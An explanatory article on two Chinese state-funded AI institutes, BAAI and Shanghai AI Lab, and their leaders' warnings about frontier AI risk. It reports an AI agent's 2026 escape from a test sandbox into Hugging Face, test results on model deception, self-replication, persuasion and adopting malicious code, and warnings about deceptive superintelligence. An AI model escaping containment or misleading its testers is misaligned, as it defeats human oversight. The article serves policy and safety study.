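# BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab: Chinese State-Funded Institutes on Frontier AI Risk

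## The two institutes and who funds them

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) are Chinese research institutes that build large AI models and get most or all of their funding from the government. The heads of both have warned publicly that very capable AI could do severe harm. Their state funding raises the question of whether they can host a debate about AI risk that the state does not direct.

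Like BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab, the American and British AI safety institutes, set up in late 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, are government-backed. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work, lists BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab among the most promising partners for the two foreign institutes. Whether an institute takes state money matters less than what its funder can do when a researcher says something unwelcome, and whether the funder does it.

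### What the warnings are about

Frontier AI risk is the chance of severe harm from the most capable general AI systems. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, or from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend.

A 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun of BAAI and six co-authors, summarised in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, gives an example of how an AI can satisfy an instruction without doing what people wanted. An AI with the goal of making people smile could make them happy, but it could also stimulate their muscles. With a weak system this is a nuisance, because people can switch it off. Huang and his co-authors worried about a system capable enough to behave well until nobody can switch it off, an idea they took from the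 philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese institute's commitment to "AI safety" is hard to interpret unless it is clear which kind its staff have in mind. Calls for safe, reliable and controllable AI in Chinese Communist Party (CCP) documents have historically referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology more than to the behaviour of the systems themselves. In 2024, the "safety and values" category of FlagEval, BAAI's platform for testing models, mixed the two senses. It tested whether a model would help with cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP", but not whether it could escape human control.

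### BAAI

Beijing's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian District launched BAAI in November 2018, according to Beijing Daily. The city still funds it, together with the national Ministry of Science and Technology. Three years after the launch, it had a research team of more than 260 people, 94 of them part-time "BAAI scholars" with posts elsewhere, and aimed to rank among the world's top three AI research institutions within its first decade. The founders also wanted it to help make Beijing a leading global AI centre by 2028. Huang described its job, in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do."

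BAAI first became widely known for WuDao, a family of large models that Beijing Daily called China's first home-grown model at the scale of a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). In June 2025 it released a newer family, WuJie. Liu Sitong (2026), in *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, described WuJie as including a "world model" that handles several kinds of data, a model for brain science and one for robots. In a press release carried by Barchart (2026), BAAI says it has openly released more than 200 models, which have been downloaded over a billion times. It has also spun off several start-ups.

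BAAI's founding chairman was Zhang Hongjiang. Huang, a professor at Peking University, was president under him and now chairs the board, and Wang Zhongyuan is president. Zhang and Huang have both publicly expressed concern about extreme risks from AI, and BAAI's 2023 conference brought those concerns to a large audience. Huang became chairman after voicing them, so whoever chose him did not consider the warnings disqualifying. This is modest evidence of tolerance, and it would be stronger if the warnings had conflicted with anything the government wanted.

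### Shanghai AI Lab

Shanghai AI Lab is two years younger than BAAI. Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled it in 2020 at the World AI Conference, the city's annual showcase for the industry. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime, which the US government has sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. Tang died in late 2023, and Zhou Bowen took over in mid-2024. Zhou had spent more than a decade at IBM and had also run AI research at the online retailer JD.com. He was still director and chief scientist when Jiang Qingling (2026) reported on one of his speeches that September in *周伯文：科学研究是下一个编程*.

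The laboratory's models are called Intern, or *Shusheng* ("scholar") in Chinese. InternLM is its line of general language models, and Intern-S is a line for scientific work. In July 2026 Zhou launched an upgraded research platform under the Intern name, meant to support scientists from hypothesis to physical experiment. He also proposed the "AI-45° law", the principle that capability and safety should advance at the same rate.

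The Shanghai city government funds the laboratory. National money probably reaches it as well, but the evidence is indirect, consisting of descriptions that suggest a national mission rather than budget figures. Unofficial Chinese sources class it as a "national laboratory", the top rank of Chinese research institution. Fan Jialai and Jiang Haixiao (2026) interviewed its director, Zhou Bowen, for the Shanghai news site The Paper. Their article, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*, called the laboratory part of China's national strategic scientific forces. Two days earlier, Huang Hai (2026), in *WAIC大咖说*, had introduced Zhou as chief scientist of "Pujiang Laboratory". This is apparently a second name for the same institute, since Zhou made the same comparisons in both interviews, including one to textile mills that replaced their water wheels with steam engines but stayed beside the river.

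Shanghai AI Lab has one of the largest and best clusters of safety research in China, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on the views of three Chinese researchers. The essay adds that BAAI has not been a major producer of such research, despite Huang's warnings.

### What "new R&D institute" means

MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, classes the Shanghai laboratory as one of China's "new R&D institutes" in its *Profile* of the lab. The state created this category because its traditional laboratories were poor at turning research into products. BAAI has the same features: a local government as founder, a board with a chairman, and a president who runs the research. Beijing's city government counts ten such institutes in the capital, in fields that include AI.

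The basic rules are in the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019). An institute of this kind is a legal person in its own right and can register in one of three forms:

- a "private non-enterprise unit", roughly a non-profit;
- a "public institution", the usual form for Chinese universities and hospitals;
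- a company.

A new-type R&D institution should have several sources of income. It may hire on the open market at market salaries, and it chooses its own research topics. On paper, this gives it much more freedom than an old-style state laboratory. *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), on the Beijing government's website, adds that the capital's institutes give their researchers stable long-term support and more freedom in how they spend research funds.

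Under the same rules, funders should sit on the board, which picks the president. Whoever establishes an institute can dissolve it. The funder or supervising body is to prevent the institute from expanding beyond research and technical services. Every institute should have a Party organisation to ensure that the Party's leadership is "fully and properly implemented".

Shanghai's local version is the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *上海市新型研发机构备案与绩效评价管理办法* (2025), in force since January 2026. It separates institutes that private groups start from those with strategic tasks for the nation or the city. Government departments plan and set up the strategic institutes and can tie those institutes' budgets to tasks. Zhou's laboratory belongs in the strategic group if the descriptions of it as a strategic national force are right.

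Researchers can still have real freedom within this structure. Zhou told Fan and Jiang that committees at his laboratory led by younger scientists decide research directions, divide up resources and judge results, and that a doctoral student with a good idea had ended up running a larger team than some senior colleagues. This freedom applies to choosing research projects, and neither the ministry's rules nor Zhou's account extends it to public criticism of policy.

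### A "private" institute with public money

The category also explains how BAAI can be described as both private and state-supported. On 11 June 2023, Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* reported on BAAI's conference and called the host "a private non-profit organization". A day later, Li Panpan's *OpenAI CEO*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the non-profit had received support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government.

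Both descriptions can be accurate. "Private" here most likely refers to the first legal form above, the private non-enterprise unit. In ordinary Chinese usage, that form is for non-profits that private individuals run without government money. But the ministry encourages local governments to help new R&D institutes with buildings, equipment and running costs, whatever their legal form. The word therefore describes how an institute is registered, not who founded or funds it. BAAI was founded and is funded largely by the government, so it is not private in the usual English sense.

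### The American blacklist

The United States put BAAI on its Entity List, an export blacklist, on 25 March 2025. Suppliers need a government licence to provide listed organisations with American goods or technology covered by the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced 80 additions that day in *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). It listed twelve of them for developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users "with close ties to the country's military-industrial complex". Inquirer's *US slaps trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* places BAAI among the twelve.

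BAAI protested at once, saying in a statement that it was "shocked" that "a private non-profit scientific research institution" should be on such a list, as quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. According to Cheng Yu's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025), the statement also said that BAAI's research is open to everyone and that it has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety.

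Neither side's case is easy to assess. American officials may list an organisation when they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. In the announcement, they accused the twelve organisations as a group and gave no facts about any one of them. BAAI's defence does not fully answer the charge, since military users can download an open model as easily as anyone else. The listing concerns whom BAAI's work serves, which does not show whether the institute can argue freely about loss of control or says only what the ministry likes. In practice, the listing affects BAAI's access to American technology and partners. This may last, because the government committee in charge can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

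### Four tests of independence

Neither the legal form nor the blacklisting settles whether people at these institutes can speak freely about AI risk. Four tests come closer.

1. Who pays, and who appoints the leaders? The state pays for most or all of both institutes, and under the ministry's model funders sit on the board that picks the head. By this test neither is independent. But the test measures the power that funders hold, and they may seldom use it.

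2. Do speakers say things that official policy does not yet say, or that it rejects? Logogram argues that Chinese experts have considerable leeway where the top leadership has not settled on a view, and that prudent ones avoid contradicting it where it has. A warning that runs ahead of policy is therefore weaker evidence than one that policy rejects. Agreement is hardly evidence at all. In July 2026 Zhou compared AI to a tiger cub that might turn on people once it has grown, and in the same interview praised China's leaders for their steady line on "coordinating development and security". He may well believe both. Logogram does give one good reason to take such statements as more than a show for foreigners: most of the ones it collected were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to Chinese audiences.

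3. Does the institute publish results that embarrass Chinese developers or the state? A speech about humanity's future need not offend anyone in particular. A table showing that a named Chinese company's model helps with weapons or deceives its users can cost that company customers, and it may annoy the officials who promote the industry. Results that embarrass only American companies would show much less.

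4. Can the public hear opposing views? A debate needs people who disagree on the record, for instance a scientist who thinks the danger exaggerated and another who thinks China's rules too weak to contain it. Foreign guests can supply some of this. It counts for more when Chinese speakers contradict each other, or an official, since they are the ones with something to lose.

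## The Beijing Academy's 2023 conference and its leaders' warnings

Every June BAAI holds a conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and the programme shows publicly whose views on AI risk the institute is willing to host. The 2023 conference, held on 9 and 10 June, is the best known. It came six months after the launch of ChatGPT and followed an open letter, published in March by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, that asked for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4.

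More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part in the conference, some of them online, and it focused particularly on risks and ethics, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). A deputy science minister and a deputy mayor of Beijing, representing BAAI's two main public funders, gave opening speeches. Huang Tiejun then presented WuDao 3.0, a new set of open models.

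### LeCun against Tegmark

On the first day Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued by video that the language models of the time were a dead end, and predicted that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use them. PingWest (2023) published a rough transcript in *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In LeCun's argument, each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and these errors are independent, so an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and under 1% for 500. This relies on the strong assumption that a model cannot notice and repair a mistake.

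LeCun's alternative, which nobody had built, would predict the results of its possible actions and choose the plan with the lowest "cost". Engineers would hard-wire some of the costs as safety limits. Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, raised the concern that these hard-wired costs might not work as specified. LeCun replied that designing costs in line with human values was "eminently doable", and that a single mistake would not let AI systems escape and take over. He said that risks existed but careful engineering could deal with them. He compared asking in 2023 whether superintelligence could be safe to asking an engineer in 1930 about turbojets, which had not yet been invented.

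LeCun qualified this reassurance, saying that if superintelligent systems turned out to be language models of the current kind, "then of course we should be scared", because nobody could control them.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, spoke next. The host mentioned the pause letter and told the audience that a few of its signatories were in the room. Tegmark expected AI to eventually take over AI development, which might cut the wait for a better version from a year to a day. That would make competition between the great powers a "suicide race", he said, because it would not matter who first built a superintelligence that nobody could control. Global Times quotes him welcoming the Global Security Initiative, a Chinese government proposal, as an example of "Chinese wisdom and leadership".

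### The safety and alignment forum

The second day included a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that takes no government money, co-hosted the forum with BAAI and moderated it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023). Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the forum by video. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might surpass human experts in nearly every field within a decade. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he wanted countries to write common standards together, find verifiable ways to build trust in each other's safety work, and share more technical advances in safety. He cited the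 International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

Altman wanted China in particular to contribute researchers, because alignment was hard enough to need "the best minds from around the world", as quoted in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI* (Zheng, 2023). In the question session, he said that making AI safe also meant understanding what users in different countries prefer, which needed much more input. He also said that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models, but he didn't name one or give a date. Of all these requests, only verification would have required much from the Chinese government.

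Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) of Tsinghua then held a dialogue. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports that they disagreed more about the source of the danger than about its seriousness. Russell worried most that technology companies would keep building stronger systems whatever the risk, until humans lost control of their future as gorillas had lost theirs to humans. He also drew the opposite lesson from aviation to LeCun's, arguing that engineers can explain how an aeroplane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but nobody can explain in this way why a large language model behaves as it does.

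Yao thought that people had to sort out their own problems before they could control AI. He said nobody should assume that machines are fair, because their owners may want to change other people's behaviour and can hide that intention in complicated programs. He wanted countries to agree on how to govern AGI before anyone built it and an arms race began. His remark about owners applies to governments as well as companies, but he names neither in Wallstreetcn's report.

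Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak about the risks of AI, gave the closing talk. He first described "mortal computation", in which a network runs on analogue hardware and uses far less energy, but what it learns cannot be separated from that particular hardware. He then warned that superintelligence might come much sooner than he had previously thought. He expected people to want to use it to manipulate voters and win wars, and he expected the systems to become extremely good at deception. A system that was good enough at deception would not need to act directly. It could get a building in Washington invaded, he said, just by convincing people that they were saving democracy by doing so.

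Hinton knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a much more intelligent one. His one small comfort was that AI systems, because people build them, may lack the aggressive goals that evolution gave humans. He had no solution and told the young researchers in the audience that he hoped they would find one.

Huang also spoke at the forum. He said that humans would struggle to control something more intelligent than themselves, and that people knew too little about building safe AI to end the discussion. The day before, Zhu had answered LeCun's assurance that the problem was manageable with "I agree with that." The two BAAI scientists therefore leaned toward different views in public, although Zhu made only one short remark while moderating, with more questions to get through. Speakers at the conference disagreed about how dangerous AI is, but none of the disagreements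 in these accounts was about Chinese policy.

### Zhang Hongjiang's warnings

Zhang, who chaired BAAI at the time, was milder than Hinton. He told WIRED's Will Knight (2023), in *Chinese and US Scientists Are Equally Unsettled by AI*, that Chinese researchers were deeply concerned too, and that several of them, including BAAI's director, had signed the pause letter. But BAAI had long concentrated on more immediate risks. Zhang said there would "definitely" be more work on alignment, and added that smarter models could make things safer.

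That October he signed the first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as partner host. Zhang, Huang and Wang Zhongyuan all signed for BAAI, alongside Hinton, Russell, Yao and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Industry signatories included Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they proposed five red lines, or dangers that nobody should tolerate:

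- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
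- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The ban on deception protects the other bans, since test results are worthless if a model can fool its testers. A regulator would need definitions of "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" before it could enforce any of them.

The signatories also proposed ways for governments to enforce the lines. Developers would have to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability and show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its rules. Developers and government funders would put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety.

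On the second day the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). A press report on Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* page called the officials' presence a signal of "tacit official endorsement". This is weak evidence of endorsement, because the organisers did not report which part of the proposal the officials liked. A national register would give a government more power over its companies, while an international audit would limit the government itself.

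Later that month Zhang spoke on a panel in Beijing. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates his remarks. He said he had heard that 95% of research spending on nuclear power equipment goes into safety, and asked whether AI shouldn't spend 10% or 15%, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction." This was a very blunt remark for a Chinese audience, though the share he suggested was less than half the one he had put his name to a few weeks earlier.

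Zhang wanted every new model to pass a safety certification before release. On the panel, he argued openly with Li Hang about whether small specialised models could survive competition from large ones. He also dismissed people who thought large models would soon hit their limits as "not real practitioners". He expected the current approach to keep working, which helps explain his fears.

Zhang repeated the point about deception in a Financial Times interview that June, *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024), whose headline gave his view that AI should never be able to deceive humans. In September he signed the next IDAIS statement, in Venice. By December 2025 he was saying that superintelligence could bring the first major technological revolution to reduce the number of human jobs, according to Zhang Xinyue's *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (2025).

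### The Hugging Face break-in and the 2026 interview

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. WIRED reported in August that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped such environments.

Zhang discussed the break-in that September on the sidelines of a forum in Singapore, as reported in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). The damage concerned him less than the fact that nobody had designed the model to do harm. It could plan its own behaviour "without realizing the risks involved". He thought AI might have crossed some red lines. That is debatable under the 2024 wording, because the line on cyberattacks requires serious losses or equivalent harm, and Zhang himself played down the harm. A stricter line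 would cover the break-in regardless of how much harm it caused.

Zhang returned to the nuclear comparison to explain where it fails. Nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that satellites and seismic sensors can detect, whereas an AI model is software and much harder to track. A limited number of state institutions carry out nuclear tests, but companies all over the world build AI, and they care most about commercial success. He concluded that nobody could rely on countries or companies to restrain themselves, and that supervision had to cross borders. He accepted that a country that pauses may see another catch up, but said that "national interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival."

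Taken literally, Zhang's statement applies to China as much as to the United States, and it is the strongest in his record. But he named no Chinese policy that should change, and his example of a failure came from the United States.

It is also unclear how far Zhang speaks for BAAI. In 2017, a year before BAAI's launch, he joined Source Code Capital, a venture capital firm whose investments include ByteDance. Yicai introduced him first as an investment partner and second as BAAI's founding chairman. He was BAAI's chairman when he spoke in 2023 but not when he spoke in 2026, so his later remarks are best read as his own views.

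Zhang's job as an investor makes him more believable, because someone who profits from AI companies has little to gain from telling them to spend less on capability and more on testing. However, certification rules can also protect established companies from newcomers. More importantly, Zhang has a career outside BAAI, so his freedom to speak is weak evidence that people whose salaries come from the institute can speak freely too.

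### Huang Tiejun's record

Huang has written about machines that surpass humans for longer than almost anyone in Chinese AI. In 2015 he was hopeful, writing that a "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than people, though it remained to be seen whether humanity would meet "angels or devils". Logogram follows his views from 2015 onward.

Huang's 2021 paper was darker and identified three sources of danger in AGI: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people cannot control. It proposed understanding the systems better, aligning and controlling them, and standardising how developers build and secure them. The paper was one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of the subject, but Logogram finds it muddled. It proposed evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but a paragraph later called this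 extremely difficult and said that only a complete simulation of a human brain would work.

Huang signed the pause letter in 2023, but by mid-2025 his emphasis had shifted. When an interviewer asked whether capability and safety were at odds, he said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. However, he credited the letter with holding back GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

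The two positions can be reconciled, since a pause might give those building defenses time to catch up. But the later position does not require any developer, including BAAI, to wait, and it depends on someone funding the defenses. Huang has called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, but doubts that this will happen.

### BAAI's own safety research

Logogram's criticism that BAAI talks about safety more than it works on it has a good deal of support. When BAAI launched FlagEval at the 2023 conference, the platform scored models on accuracy, efficiency and robustness. By 2024 it had a safety category, but that category didn't cover loss of control.

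Concordia AI's newsletter from that summer covered three months of Chinese work on AI safety, including the forum at BAAI's conference. The technical research it highlighted came from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University, and from a group at Peking University, not from BAAI. Zhang, Huang and Wang had all urged developers to put a third of their research budgets into safety, and if BAAI had done so, the results would be easy to see.

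Bringing people together is still useful work, and few other Chinese organisations could have put Altman, Hinton and a deputy science minister on one programme. The discussions may also have had effects. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. But hosting also benefited BAAI, which could cite its safety dialogues when it protested against the American blacklisting.

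Coverage of the later conferences has mostly been about products. In June 2024 it focused on a set of open-source models and tools. Jiang (2024) presented these as part of China's answer to American restrictions in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption*. In June 2025 the coverage focused on the WuJie models. Business reporters tend to write about launches, and the 2023 conference had launches too, so this coverage cannot show that safety was no longer on the programme.

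AI safety was on the agenda of BAAI's June 2026 conference, which drew more than 10,000 people on site by BAAI's count. BAAI's press release, carried by Barchart, lists it as one of about eight topics, alongside robots and "the token economy". Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, spoke about security and trust in AI agents, and Huang discussed the risks of deploying such agents widely. Wang's report on BAAI's own research that year covered models, agents, software and hardware, but the release mentions no safety research in it.

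Wang also sat on a panel that discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. By BAAI's account, the participants agreed that "self-evolving AI may become a catalyst for future advances". Two years earlier, Wang had signed a statement whose first red line was self-improvement without human approval. The two positions are consistent if people approve each step, but the release does not mention that condition. The mood at the conference may also have been less optimistic than the release suggests, since a WIRED article about what appears to be the same event is titled *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*.

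BAAI has not been a partner host of the IDAIS meetings since 2024. The scientists returned to China in July 2025 for a meeting in Shanghai, and Shanghai AI Lab was one of the two Chinese hosts.

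## Shanghai AI Lab's AI-45° law and its tests of frontier models

While BAAI has mainly brought people together, Shanghai AI Lab has proposed a principle for how AI should develop, trained a model to illustrate it, and published two long reports on its tests of other developers' models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

Zhou Bowen presented the AI-45° law at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. The principle is that AI should advance in the long run along a 45° line on a chart with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) adds that short swings are acceptable, but that AI should not stay below or above the line for long because that would hold back development and industrial use.

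That December, Zhou and three colleagues defined the law more fully in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024). They wrote that capability and safety should ideally improve "at the same rate", but that strict adherence is "not mandatory". They allowed some flexibility "within a defined range" but never defined the range. They thought safety was far behind capability, and called the result "crippled AI".

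That paper criticizes only too little safety. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Zhou co-wrote, revives the concern about too much, warning that rising above the line "may unnecessarily stall innovation". This makes the law easier to reconcile with the official formula of balancing development and security. It is also an odd concern if, as the same authors believe, the leading models all have much more capability than safety.

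Two thresholds lie below the diagonal, where capability exceeds safety. The red line marks irreversible and catastrophic outcomes, for which the 2024 paper uses the five IDAIS red lines. The yellow line is an earlier warning threshold. Models need only basic testing until they reach it, and stricter tests and safeguards once they pass it. Yang and colleagues offer this as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

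### Three layers and five levels

To put the law into practice, the 2024 paper sorts safety techniques into three layers. The layers are based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between noticing a pattern, predicting an intervention's effect, and working out what would have happened otherwise.

- **Approximate alignment** fits a model to human values using examples. In supervised fine-tuning, for instance, developers train it on questions paired with answers that reflect the values they want.
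- **The intervenable layer** lets people check and change a model's reasoning. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers alter features or neurons inside the model and watch how its behaviour changes.
- **The reflectable layer** has the system examine its own choices. One method is a world model, a mathematical representation of how the system affects its surroundings, which it can use to compare the results of different actions.

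The paper also defines five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. In December 2024 it placed Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Shanghai AI Lab's own InternLM on the first and lowest level, and an early version of OpenAI's o1 on the second.

The boundaries between the layers are not firm. The 2024 paper puts reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, in the intervenable layer, but Sun and colleagues list it under alignment.

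### What the angle measures

The paper gives neither axis a unit, and without units an angle means very little. If a model's capability score rises by 20 points while its safety score rises by 10, the angle is arctan(10/20), or about 27°. If safety is scored out of 200 instead of 100, the same improvement counts as 20 points and the angle becomes 45°.

Equal growth also leaves an existing gap in place. A model that scores 60 for capability and 40 for safety, then gains 20 points on each, ends up at 80 and 60, with the same 20-point gap. This model does well by the paper's definition, which concerns rates of improvement. But the danger zones depend on a model's position on the chart, and it is no closer to the diagonal. A developer who starts from behind has to improve safety faster than capability to catch up, which means following a path steeper than 45°.

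Shanghai AI Lab's method of scoring capability would not supply the unit that the AI-45° law lacks. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the first of the two risk reports, rescales each benchmark so that the worst model tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. A model that scores 60 where the others range from 20 to 80 gets (60 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.67. If a new model then scores 100, the first model drops to 0.5. The method is reasonable for ranking models at a given time, but it cannot show how fast any of them is improving.

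Sun and colleagues plotted real models using scores from an outside benchmarking site. GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 all scored much higher on capability than on safety. The gap may well be real, but the plot cannot show how large it is, because harder safety tests would widen it and easier ones would close it.

The 2024 paper also does not say who must stop when safety lags. Its governance section has four short paragraphs on topics such as oversight across a system's life, and none gives anyone a duty to pause. The 2025 follow-up goes a little further, with an argument modelled on mathematical induction. Developers start with a system verifiably within a safety margin and make sure that each upgrade keeps it there. If every step holds, the system stays safe however capable it becomes.

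The approach therefore depends on verifying each upgrade, and the authors accept that systems will "inevitably" meet risks their safeguards don't cover. For those cases they add a reset, in which the system halts, someone redefines the margin, and work resumes from a newly verified checkpoint. They do not say who would order the halt or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The best reply to these objections is that Zhou and his colleagues call the law a guiding principle and never meant it as a measurement. As a guide to spending and research it makes sense, because anyone who puts more effort into capability should also put more into safety. It could even embarrass a developer that does almost no safety work. But a spending rule needs a number. An auditor could check the one-third share in the IDAIS statement, but the AI-45° paper names no share, so a developer can endorse the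 law without changing anything.

### SafeWork-R1

In July 2025 the laboratory released SafeWork-R1, a model meant to show that safety and capability can rise together. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles images and text. They trained it further in stages by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that automated verifiers scored well against several principles. They also added ways to check and correct the model's reasoning step by step while it answers.

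The laboratory reported an average gain of 46.54% over the base model on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general capability. It described the model's safety as state of the art compared with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, two leading models at the time. It also applied the method to three other base models, which makes it less likely that the result was specific to one base model.

Much of this resembles ordinary training, since by mid-2025 many developers were finishing their models with reinforcement learning and automated graders. The method is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory's own distinction between "Make AI Safe", which adds safety after a model exists, and "Make Safe AI", which builds it in from the start. Teaching another company's finished model to behave better looks like "Make AI Safe". On the law's chart, more safety at the same capability moves a model straight up.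 A model below the line needs that improvement, but the improvement does not show that safety can keep pace when capability rises again.

### The July 2025 framework and report

The laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in the same month. The framework analyses a risk by considering where people deploy a system, where the threat comes from, and which of the system's capabilities would make the harm possible. It defines red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as concrete scenarios that could lead to them.

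The July 2025 risk report applied the framework to 18 models available by 10 July. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the others came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Under the framework, green-zone models are fit for routine use with continuous monitoring, while yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers of red-zone models should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control.

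| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
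| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

No model was in the red zone, but how reassuring this is depends on where the researchers set the thresholds. On a test of honesty, about 83% of the models made statements under pressure that contradicted beliefs they had shown, yet most models were still rated green for deception.

The report describes itself as guided by the AI-45° law, but it uses thresholds to define its zones and doesn't calculate an angle. The two approaches can give conflicting results. Shanghai AI Lab found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models. If those models were also more capable, they were moving down and to the right on Zhou's chart, away from the 45° line. Yet none of them had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence.

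The yellow zone is also hard to apply in practice because 13 of the 18 models were open. Anyone could download them and run them privately, so their developers could not control how they were deployed.

### The February 2026 report

The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updates five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. It lists 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese, all available by the end of January 2026. It gives scores for each model but does not sort the models into zones, and it concludes that "current risks are manageable". The table shows results from three of its tests for the ten models that took all three.

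| Model (developer) | Cyber offence score, 0 to 1 | Changed another model's vote | Adopted malicious code despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.335 | 77% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.280 | 65% | 21% |
| Qwen3-max (Alibaba) | 0.190 | 88% | 65% |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 (ByteDance) | 0.170 | 94% | 83% |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 0.166 | 84% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0.161 | 93% | 3% |
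| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | 0.153 | 68% | 66% |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 0.075 | 92% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 0.063 | 71% | 87% |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.012 | 79% | 70% |

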